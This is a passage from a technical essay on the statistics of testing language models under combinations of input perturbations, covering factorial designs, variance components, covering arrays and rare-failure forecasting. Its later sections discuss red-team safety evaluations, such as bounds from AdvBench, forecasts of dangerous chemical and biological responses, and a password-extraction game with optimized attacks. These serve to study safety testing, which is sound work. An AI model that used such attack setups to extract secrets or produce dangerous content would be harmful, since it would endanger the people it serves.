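Testers often pick a few combinations instead and run a whole benchmark on each, in which case the spread between combinations does matter. If accuracy varies across combinations with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten randomly chosen combinations has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, however long the benchmark is.

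### The cost of prediction

To predict combinations without testing them, a tester has to assume that interactions stop at some order and then estimate every Walsh coefficient up to that order. With exact scores, one well-chosen test per coefficient would be enough. With noisy scores, each coefficient estimated from m balanced tests has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single result. The errors in K coefficients add up, so the squared prediction error, averaged over all combinations, is

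Kσ²/m

A pass/fail result at 80% accuracy has a variance of 0.16. Keeping the typical error to 2 percentage points therefore takes 0.16/0.02² = 400 tests per coefficient.

| Highest order of interaction | Coefficients, 10 switches | Tests | Coefficients, 20 switches | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average only) | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Single effects | 11 | 4,400 | 21 | 8,400 |
| Pairs | 56 | 22,400 | 211 | 84,400 |
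| Triples | 176 | 70,400 | 1,351 | 540,400 |
| All orders | 1,024 | 409,600 | 1,048,576 | 419 million |

The first row gives the error of the average itself. In the last row, the tester measures every combination 400 times, so there are no untested combinations left to predict.

*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proves that turning each switch on with probability one half is close to optimal whatever the highest order of interaction is, so the tester can use the same plan for every row of the table. The number of tests proven to be enough is far larger than the table suggests. For n switches and interactions up to order k, it grows as k·n³ᵏ·ln n, which is already several million for pairs among ten switches. This is a worst-case bound, partly because a random set of combinations can happen to make two effects hard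 to tell apart.

More tests don't reduce the error from interactions that the fitted model leaves out. In the earlier example with typos, missing separators and line breaks, the best additive fit has a root-mean-square error of 3.4 points, even when all eight scores are known exactly. Arif and colleagues' predictions of triples from pairs probably worked because their landscapes contained little interaction beyond pairs.

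### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design is a balanced selection of combinations, such as half or an eighth of them. It avoids the chance imbalances of a random selection, but makes some effects impossible to separate. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an extreme example of four runs of a chemical process in which the higher temperature always comes with the lower catalyst concentration, so any difference in yield could be due to either.

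The mixing is less obvious in larger designs. Suppose the tester in the prompt example runs only the four combinations with an even number of changes.

| Changes present | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Typos, no separators | 60 |
| Typos, line breaks | 78 |
| No separators, line breaks | 86 |

The two prompts with line breaks average 82%, and the two without average 75%. Line breaks seem to raise accuracy by 7 points, but their true average effect is +1. The other 6 points come from the interaction between typos and missing separators. In these four prompts, line breaks appear exactly when the prompt has either typos or missing separators but not both, so the tester can't separate the effect of line breaks from that interaction.

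Statisticians call this aliasing, and a good design confines it to effects that are likely to be small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used such a design for five choices in training a small language model, running the 16 of 32 combinations with an odd number of choices switched on. Those choices are not input changes, but the arithmetic is the same. In this design, each single effect is aliased only with the four-way interaction among the other choices, and each pairwise interaction only with the three-way interaction among the other three.

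One of the larger contrasts, +0.0116 on the model's prediction error, could therefore come from an interaction between two choices or from one among the other three. Sengupta repeated all 16 combinations with a new random seed and got nearly the same value, but distinguishing the two explanations requires testing some of the other 16 combinations. He also found that the noise has to be estimated from repeats. When he inferred it from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming most were zero, the result was about six times too high because many of the effects were real.

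With ten switches, a design of this kind needs only 128 of the 1,024 combinations to estimate all 56 single and pair coefficients without mixing them with one another. Each estimate is still mixed with seven higher-order interaction coefficients. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), the usual justification for ignoring this is that higher-order interactions are negligible, but whether that holds for language models is in dispute.

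For prompts, testing only a fraction of the combinations may not reduce the number of trials needed. The same paper cites a result by Pashley and Bind that a fraction and the full design are equally precise for the same number of units, if every effect is the same for every unit. A tester with 10,240 trials could put 80 questions to each of 128 combinations or 10 questions to each of all 1,024. The second plan is about as precise and doesn't mix any effects together. A program can usually assemble any combination of edits with no extra work, so a fraction is worthwhile mainly when each combination needs separate work, such as a person checking that the correct answer hasn't changed.

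Sometimes combining many changes makes no sense. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study designs in which every prompt contains exactly k of the available components. Ordinary fractional designs don't apply, so they try to use each component equally often, and likewise each pair. With ten changes, three at a time and 60 prompts, each change should appear 18 times and each pair 4 times. Such a design can't show how much the changes lower the score compared with a clean prompt, because every prompt tested contains three changes. If each change lowered the score by one more point and the clean prompt's score were three points higher, all the results would be the same. Adding the clean prompt to the test set solves this, provided the effects add.

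Testing a fraction of the configurations can also show that pair interactions matter less than expected. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations of a system that looks up documents before it answers, and ran 167, enough to estimate all 28 pair interactions. It predicted that these interactions would account for at least 20% of the variance in how faithful the answers were to the documents, but the results didn't confirm this.

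### Recovering a few large coefficients

A tester may believe that only a few interactions matter without knowing which ones. Kang and colleagues' method deliberately uses aliasing to find them. A design with 2ᵇ combinations divides the Walsh coefficients into 2ᵇ groups and gives the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them, and the sum of a group with one is close to that coefficient's value.

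To identify that coefficient, the tester runs the same combinations again with one switch flipped in all of them. A coefficient changes sign if the switch belongs to its set and stays the same otherwise. Suppose a group's total is −3. Flipping the line breaks leaves it at −3, but flipping either the typos or the separators changes it to +3. The coefficient must then be the one for typos and separators together. Kang and colleagues save tests by flipping several switches at once in patterns from error-correcting codes. They then subtract the coefficients they have found from the group totals and recheck groups that contained more than one.

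The method needs about C·2ᵇ·t·log₂ n tests for n switches, where C is the number of separate groupings and t is roughly the highest order the method can identify. With the paper's settings (C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5), ten switches need about 12,800 tests, more than twelve times the number of possible combinations. Twenty switches need about 16,600, or 1.6% of all combinations. The method therefore makes sense only when there are many switches.

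Butler and colleagues reduced the number of tests by fitting decision trees to random combinations and computing the coefficients from the trees. They used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n tests for an input with n parts, which would be at most about 690 for twenty switches. But this is a rule of thumb that they tried on larger inputs, with 60 to 512 parts.

Both methods need the landscape to have few large coefficients, mostly of low order. Butler and colleagues' also relies on large interactions having large coefficients among their subsets. When researchers hide words, models seem to meet the first condition. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions almost reproduced a model's output for every masked version of a question. (For a question with 13 words, 3% is still about 250 interactions.)

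These studies used finely graded outputs such as log-odds. Pass/fail scores under combined perturbations may be much harder to predict from a small number of tests. For example, if only one combination fails, all the coefficients other than the average are equally large, so none matters more than the rest.

### Detecting one interaction

A tester may only want to know whether two particular changes interact. The interaction contrast combines four measured accuracies, so its variance is the sum of their four variances. With N independent trials in each condition and an accuracy of about 80%, that is

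4 × 0.16/N = 0.64/N

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real contrast at the 5% significance level, the tester needs the contrast to be 2.8 times its standard error. For a contrast of 2 points,

N = 2.8² × 0.64/0.02² ≈ 12,500

Detecting a 2-point interaction between two changes takes about 12,500 trials in each of the four conditions, or about 50,000 in total. Detecting a 2-point effect of a single change takes about 12,500 trials in total, a quarter as many. A three-way interaction of 2 points takes about 200,000.

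If the tester spreads the 50,000 trials evenly over all combinations of ten switches, the same trials can be used to test all 45 pairs. Each pair's contrast, averaged over the other switches, is as precise as if the tester had used every trial for that pair alone. But with 45 tests at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to interact by chance even if none did, and correcting for this roughly doubles the number of trials needed.

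Asking the same questions in all four conditions gives the same precision with fewer questions, because some questions are easier than others whatever the prompt, and these differences cancel in the contrast. If results on the same question have a correlation of r between any two conditions, the number of questions needed falls to 12,558 × (1 − r).

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating r. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, in their original form and with 15 perturbations, such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. It split the variance in pass/fail results into variance between questions and variance within questions, meaning between forms of the same question. The within-question share, which is roughly 1 − r, was about half for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for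 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Questions | Needed per condition for a 2-point contrast | Smallest contrast 1,000 questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each condition | 12,558 | 7.1 points |
| Same, within-question share of one half | 6,279 | 5.0 points |
| Same, within-question share of one quarter | 3,140 | 3.5 points |

The last two rows assume that all four conditions are equally correlated. Two heavily damaged prompts may be less correlated than two lightly altered ones, so a small pilot on the actual conditions is safer. The table still shows why small contrasts in single models are hard to interpret. The GSM8K contrasts that Liu and colleagues measured were no larger than about 4 points, and most of them would be hard to distinguish from zero on a benchmark with 1,000 questions.

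Detecting a large interaction takes relatively few trials, about 126 independent ones per condition for a 20-point contrast. When Romanou and colleagues applied perturbations in pairs to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45 points, and the loss depended on which perturbation came first. They didn't compare these losses with the sum of the losses from each perturbation alone, so they didn't establish synergy.

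### Questions, prompts and repeated runs

With a fixed budget, a tester can add questions, prompts or repeated runs. Variance components show which of these is most useful. Let Q be the variance due to some questions being harder than others, and P the variance due to some prompts being worse on average. Let QP be the variance from prompts that are worse for some questions but not for others, and E the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt and question. If the tester puts N questions through each of V prompts R times, the variance of the mean score is

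Q/N + P/V + QP/(NV) + E/(NVR)

For prompts made from switches, P is the variance of the landscape of average accuracy. It shrinks only when the tester adds prompts, not questions or runs.

Romanou and colleagues' results suggest how large P can be. Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 80.1% across the 15 perturbations, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The corresponding variance, 0.00044, is about 0.25% of the variance of single pass/fail results. Nearly all of the model's within-question variation therefore came from different perturbations affecting different questions, or from chance between runs. Romanou and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they ran each prompt only once. Edits that changed the task itself are unlikely to explain much of the variation, since a judge model found lost information in only 5 of 2,400 edited questions, even though the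 check covered the riskiest kinds of edit.

A component this small can still account for most of the error in a benchmark score. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, with Q = 0.1196, P = 0.0004, QP = 0.03 and E = 0.01.

| Design | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 prompt, 1 run | 1,000 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 10,000 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 questions, 1 prompt, 1 run | 10,000 | 2.04 |
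| 1,000 questions, 10 prompts, 1 run | 10,000 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 questions, each with its own random prompt | 1,000 | 1.26 |

In the first design, P accounts for 71% of the variance of the mean, although it accounts for only 0.25% of the variance of a single result. Repeating every test ten times barely improves the accuracy. The last design, which is the random sampling of questions and combinations described at the start, is as accurate as testing ten prompts in full, with a tenth as many tests, because it averages over a thousand prompts instead of ten.

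Comparing two models on the same single prompt removes the problem only if the prompt affects both equally. In Romanou and colleagues' experiment, one perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

### Measured shares and recommended designs

Three other studies from 2026 estimated components of this kind. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed MMLU and the safety benchmark AILuminate, where other models judge the responses. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each, and measured the number of ideas and their originality. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a November tutorial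 on generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that these formulas come from. In its example, three models rate English learners' written requests, but the data are simulated, so the shares only illustrate the method.

| Study | Variance of | Share involving prompts | Share from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, most open-weight models | One answer | About half, including runs | – |
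| Romanou and colleagues, closed models | One answer | Over 25%, including runs | – |
| Messing, MMLU | Mean score | 2.7% | About 0.2% or less |
| Messing, AILuminate | Mean score | Under 0.5% alone, 12.4% with judge | Under 0.5% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | One response | 36.4% alone, 12.1% with model | 10.6% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | One response | 4.2% alone, 10.8% with model | 33.7% |
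| Kishore, simulated | One rating | 11.5% in total | 6.7% |

These shares are hard to compare. Messing's are shares of the error of a mean in a particular design, which for MMLU had 200 questions, four prompts and eight runs. Questions account for 80% of that error partly because there were only 200 of them. With thousands of questions, the prompts' share would be larger.

The prompts' share also depends on which prompts are tested. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Some of Haase and colleagues' prompts were designed to make the ideas more original, such as by asking the model to take on a creative persona, so their 36% doesn't measure sensitivity to perturbations.

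Messing's recommendations depend on the task. For AILuminate, the choice of judge was the largest source of error, and he suggests using three prompts and three judges with no repeated runs. This would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge scores as a single run with one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight runs would reduce it by only about another 5% and require 120 times as many. For MMLU, he recommends adding questions until they run out and then adding prompts. Spending the same budget on running each question three times with one prompt made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

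Kishore advises using six to ten paraphrases, because three or four are too few to estimate the variance due to the prompt reliably. In his simulated data, five calls with one prompt and one model raised the reliability of a rating from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

Repeated runs matter more in Haase and colleagues' experiment than on a benchmark, because chance variation between runs averages out over a benchmark's hundreds of questions, and their experiment has only one task. They warn against relying on a single response but don't recommend a number of runs. When they measured the number of ideas, the variance between runs was eight times the variance between prompts, so a tester would need to average about eight runs per prompt to bring the run-to-run variance down to the same size as the variance between prompts.

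Leaving out components also makes published error bars too narrow. Messing tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With 2,000 comparisons scored by one judge using one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With fewer comparisons, the intervals were wider and so contained that average more often.

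### PromptEval and its assumption about interactions

PromptEval, an earlier method introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), tried to get more from a small number of tests by assuming that one of these components is absent. It estimates how a model's accuracy is distributed over a fixed set of prompts. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution over 100 prompt templates with as many evaluations as two runs of the benchmark, or 2% of the number needed to test every template in full. The models tested were open and are now long out of date.

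PromptEval gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = θᵢ − βⱼ

The tester asks a small, balanced selection of questions with each prompt, fits the two sets of numbers to the results, and uses them to predict the missing results. The formula has no term for an interaction between prompt and question, so if it rates one prompt better than another on any question, it must do so on all of them. When a model passes a question with a worse prompt and fails it with a better one, PromptEval treats the result as chance. One version calculates θᵢ by adding up the effects of features such as colons and line breaks, so it also assumes that these features don't interact on the log-odds scale.

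The proof that PromptEval's estimates converge on the true distribution assumes that this model is correct. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the templates that worked best in one MMLU subject were often not the best in another, which suggests that the model isn't correct across a whole benchmark. They analysed each subject separately, and within subjects PromptEval still predicted the distribution much better than simple averages of the same few results, probably because interactions on individual questions partly cancel out in a prompt's average accuracy.

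PromptEval's estimates near the median were accurate with few tests, but its estimates for the worst and best prompts needed more. It can give only a probability for an untested pair of prompt and question, based on the prompt's results on other questions and the question's results with other prompts. It would miss a prompt that is harmless on most questions but reliably makes the model fail on one.

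## How many tests are needed to find rare failing combinations

A few thousand random tests can measure average accuracy over a million combinations, but a high average gives little information about isolated failures. A model is 99.9% accurate whether it fails one combination in a thousand on every question, or fails every combination on one question in a thousand and passes everything else. To learn which requests are vulnerable, a tester has to find the failing combinations, which can take far more tests.

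### What single tests leave behind

Wan and Wang ran every combination in a fixed library of input changes to measure how many failures a test plan misses. They took 1,500 questions about 1,065 images and applied five kinds of change to the image (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the text (typos, neighbouring keys, scanner-style errors, spacing and capital letters). Each change came in four strengths, so every question had one original version, 20 with a changed image, 20 with changed text and 400 with both. Four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, for a total of 2.6 million responses.

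| Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy with both changes (%) | Questions passing all 40 single tests | Of these, failing some combination (%) | Share of their combinations that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 145 | 61.4 | 1.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 550 | 21.3 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.5 | 67.3 | 540 | 28.7 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 73.0 | 658 | 25.8 | 0.42 |

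For both Qwen models, more than a quarter of the questions that passed every test of a single change failed at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the combinations on those questions failed. The failures were also concentrated in relatively few questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, 28.7% of these questions had at least one failure, and each of those failed about seven of its 400 combinations on average. If the failures had been spread at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one.

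The average effects in this experiment were almost perfectly additive. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 71.47% on the originals and 69.38% on average with a single change, a loss of 2.09 points. If the effects add, changing both the image and the text should lower accuracy by 4.18 points, to 67.29%. The measured figure was 67.28%, and the same calculation is right to within 0.1 points for the other three models. Joint failures still occurred, but other questions, such as those that fail under either change alone, offset them in the average. A tester who looked only at averages would therefore have wrongly concluded that image and text changes don't interact.

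Many of these failures may occur when two changes with small effects together cross a threshold, as most did in Duan and colleagues' tests. Wan and Wang recorded only whether each answer was right, so their data can't show whether this happened.

A common shortcut is to test only the strongest version of each change, which here gives 25 combinations, one for each pair of an image change and a text change. Of the questions that also passed all 25, 14.1% failed on at least one other combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. Testing the 100 combinations in which both changes have equal strength reduced these figures to 8.1% and 7.1%.

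Because each strength is a separate edit, many of the failures that the strongest combinations miss occur in combinations close to them in strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining the full-strength image change with the text change one level below full strength exposed failures on more than half of the questions that the strongest combinations had missed.

Passing results also don't carry over reliably to a newer model. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions. Qwen3-VL is more accurate overall, but it failed at least one version of 78 of those questions. On 36 of the 78, it failed only on combinations.

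### Reruns and grading checks

Wan and Wang reran all 2,209 joint failures of the two Qwen models on these questions, along with an equal number of passing combinations from the same questions. About 90% of the failures recurred. Of the combinations that had passed, 0.3% failed on the rerun for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. At least one failure recurred on 312 of the 325 affected questions.

A full rerun would probably not find many fewer failures. Passing combinations outnumber failing ones by more than 50 to 1 on the affected questions, so if 0.3% of them flipped, Qwen2.5-VL would gain about 160 new failures, compared with the 113 that disappeared. This estimate is rough because it comes from three flips. Some of the failing combinations would be different, so a list of them is less stable than the number of affected questions.

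The researchers also reviewed 71 failures on questions with only one failing combination, where a single grading error matters most. They judged 57 of them (80%) to be valid. Even if the other 14 were all grading errors, the share of affected questions across the two models would fall only from about 27% to 26%. The review didn't cover questions with several failures.

### Random tests and the rule of three

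How likely is a random sample of combinations to include a failing one? In the blurred photograph example, four of the 400 combinations failed. A tester who runs 25 different combinations leaves 375 untested and misses the problem only if all four failures are among them. The probability of that is

(375/400) × (374/399) × (373/398) × (372/397) ≈ 0.77

The tester therefore has about a 23% chance of finding a failure.

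| Failing combinations out of 400 | Chance that 25 random tests find one | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 380 |
| 4 | 23% | 210 |
| 7 | 37% | 140 |
| 20 | 73% | 55 |

With four failing combinations, the tester has to run more than half the library for a 95% chance of finding one. With twenty switches and a single failing combination, the tester would have to run about 996,000 of the 1,048,576 possible tests for the same chance.

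If a tester finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each test fails independently with probability p. All m tests then pass with probability (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/m. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

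*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That bound may be adequate for common harms but is far too weak for rare, catastrophic ones.

The limit applies to an average, so many questions could still have a failing combination, as Wan and Wang found. Qwen2.5-VL failed on fewer than 1% of combinations, yet 28.7% of the questions had at least one that failed. To show that fewer than 1% of questions are affected, a tester would need the model to pass all 400 combinations on about 300 questions, which takes 120,000 tests.

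The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat those prompts alike. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is now the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. If a human tester adapts each of a hundred prompts to the previous response, the whole session counts as one trial, not a hundred.

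Finally, the tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs the tester cares about. Finding no failures in one distribution doesn't limit the possible failure rate in another unless some assumption links the two. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real user queries, although those queries were mostly ordinary use rather than attacks.

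### Covering arrays

Software testers have long used covering arrays, which need fewer tests than random selection. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any t factors appears at least once. For three switches, the four tests 000, 110, 101 and 011 form a covering array of strength two, because any two switches take all four combinations of settings (00, 10, 01 and 11).

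These arrays grow slowly because each test covers many pairs at once. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give the exact size for pairs of on-off switches. The smallest array for k switches has N tests, where N is the smallest number that satisfies

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests are enough for ten switches, and eight for twenty. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) shows an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten switches. Testing all combinations of the ten switches would take 1,024 tests.

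The argument for stopping at pairs or triples comes from records of software faults. A tutorial published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects six studies of how many conditions had to hold for a fault to appear.

| Software | One condition (%) | Up to two (%) | Up to three (%) | Up to four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 |
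| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, planted faults | – | 53 | 74 | 89 |

No fault in these studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Researchers usually say that testing all pairs finds about 70% of faults and testing all triples finds about 90%, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) do in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Individual figures vary widely, from 53% to 97% for pairs.

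The records are also incomplete. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. The paper limits its conclusion to software whose inputs take few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events.

A fault in ordinary software often lies in a branch of the program that runs only under certain conditions, such as when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that 74% of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software tested one variable, and 94% tested at most two. They suggest this may be why most faults involve few conditions.

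There is less reason to expect the same pattern in a language model, even if the effects of input changes add up. Four changes can each slightly lower the model's margin in favour of the correct answer and cause a failure only when all four are present. Software testers would call this a four-way fault, and a set of tests designed to cover every pair or triple of changes can miss it.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may not be enough, because a model's responses vary by chance. If a pair of changes causes a failure only 10% of the time, one test will usually miss it, and it takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

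### Comparing test orders on the same questions

Wan and Wang had the results for all 400 combinations, so they could replay different test plans and count how many affected questions each would have found. Some edits leave a short question unchanged, so many combinations produce identical inputs. Each plan therefore gets 25 inputs per question, not counting duplicates.

| Affected questions found with 25 tests (%) | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
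|---|---|---|
| Random order | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| Covering arrays, average of 64 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Strongest combinations first | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Order learned from other models | 80.0 | 80.2 |

Covering arrays did better than random testing but worse than testing the strongest changes first. On all four models, even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than the strongest-first order.

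The reason is that the arrays treat strength as a separate factor from the kind of change. This gives four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. With five kinds of each change, covering all pairs of factors takes at least 25 tests. An array of that size tests blur with scanner-style errors once, at only one of 16 combinations of strengths. In the photograph example, four of those 16 combinations failed, so an array with randomly chosen strengths has a one in four chance of finding the problem, which is hardly better than choosing the tests entirely at random. Only running all 400 possible tests guarantees finding a failure that depends on both kinds of change and both strengths.

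The strongest-first order also begins by testing each pair of changes once, but always at full strength, where failures are more common on average. Many of the tests in a covering array use mild changes. Whenever an array ran out of distinct inputs, the procedure continued with the strongest remaining combinations, which may partly explain why covering arrays outperformed random testing.

Wan and Wang created the learned order by counting how often each of the 400 combinations had failed for the other three models on a separate set of images. They then tested the combinations that had failed most often first. Ten tests in this order found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% in strongest-first order. An order learned from Qwen itself on other images did barely better than one learned from other models.

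This success is evidence against the most extreme rugged view, in which failures occur at unrelated places for each question and model. If that view were right, an order learned elsewhere would do no better than chance. Some failure patterns were shared between models. For example, blur with neighbouring-key errors was the most dangerous pair for both Qwen models. Similarity between the Qwen models can't explain all of the benefit, because LLaVA gained too, by 11 points. BLIP-2's gain of 5 points could be due to chance.

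Creating a learned order from scratch requires results from other models, which took roughly 330,000 to 420,000 calls to collect. Screening 300 questions on a new model and running the 25 extra tests took 10,000 to 13,000. A learned order is therefore useful mainly when a developer already has results from earlier models. After those 25 tests, 7.5% of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had passed so far still failed on other tests, as did 6.5% of Qwen3-VL's. A learned order also can't help with kinds of change that weren't in the earlier tests.

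### Forecasting failures from near misses

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable set of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from inputs that come close to causing one. For each input, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, even if p is tiny. They convert it to a score,

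ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. They then extend the line to rarer inputs.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose that one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast failure probability is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest input in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million. The tester can make these forecasts from 1,000 inputs without observing any failures.

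Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models long out of date. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

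A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others.

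Their analysis separates three causes of error. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low, because the method assumes that the highest scores continue in a straight line. A rare kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low. To study this third cause, they built a game in which users try to extract a password, with specially optimized attacks making up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while one of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

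To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its riskiest inputs follow the line more closely. In the password game, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Another approach is to make failures more common during testing and correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, each requiring a higher score. If one in ten of the remaining inputs passes each step, six steps give an estimate of one in a million. With any method, the estimate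 depends on which prompts the tester considers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates for one rare behaviour, excessive use of computing resources, varied substantially between prompt distributions as well as between models.

Ruggedness undermines both forecasting from near misses and climbing in steps, because a failing combination may have no near misses around it. Suppose two changes occur independently, each in 5% of real inputs, so one input in 400 contains both. A test set of 100 inputs then has a 78% chance of missing the pair, while 100,000 real inputs will contain it about 250 times. If each change alone raises the risk somewhat, inputs with one change will score higher, and a forecast can partly account for the pair's risk. But if the changes are dangerous only together, inputs with only one change will score no higher than others,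 so their scores can't be used to predict the failure.

A tester who knows which changes to expect can reduce this risk by scoring a covering array, a set of input versions that together include every pair of changes at least once, alongside the random sample. With twenty possible changes, eight extra versions are enough. Measuring the probability of failure on each version, rather than just whether it fails, could reveal a dangerous pair even when the model responds correctly. But the eight versions could still miss a pair that is dangerous only when some third change is absent.
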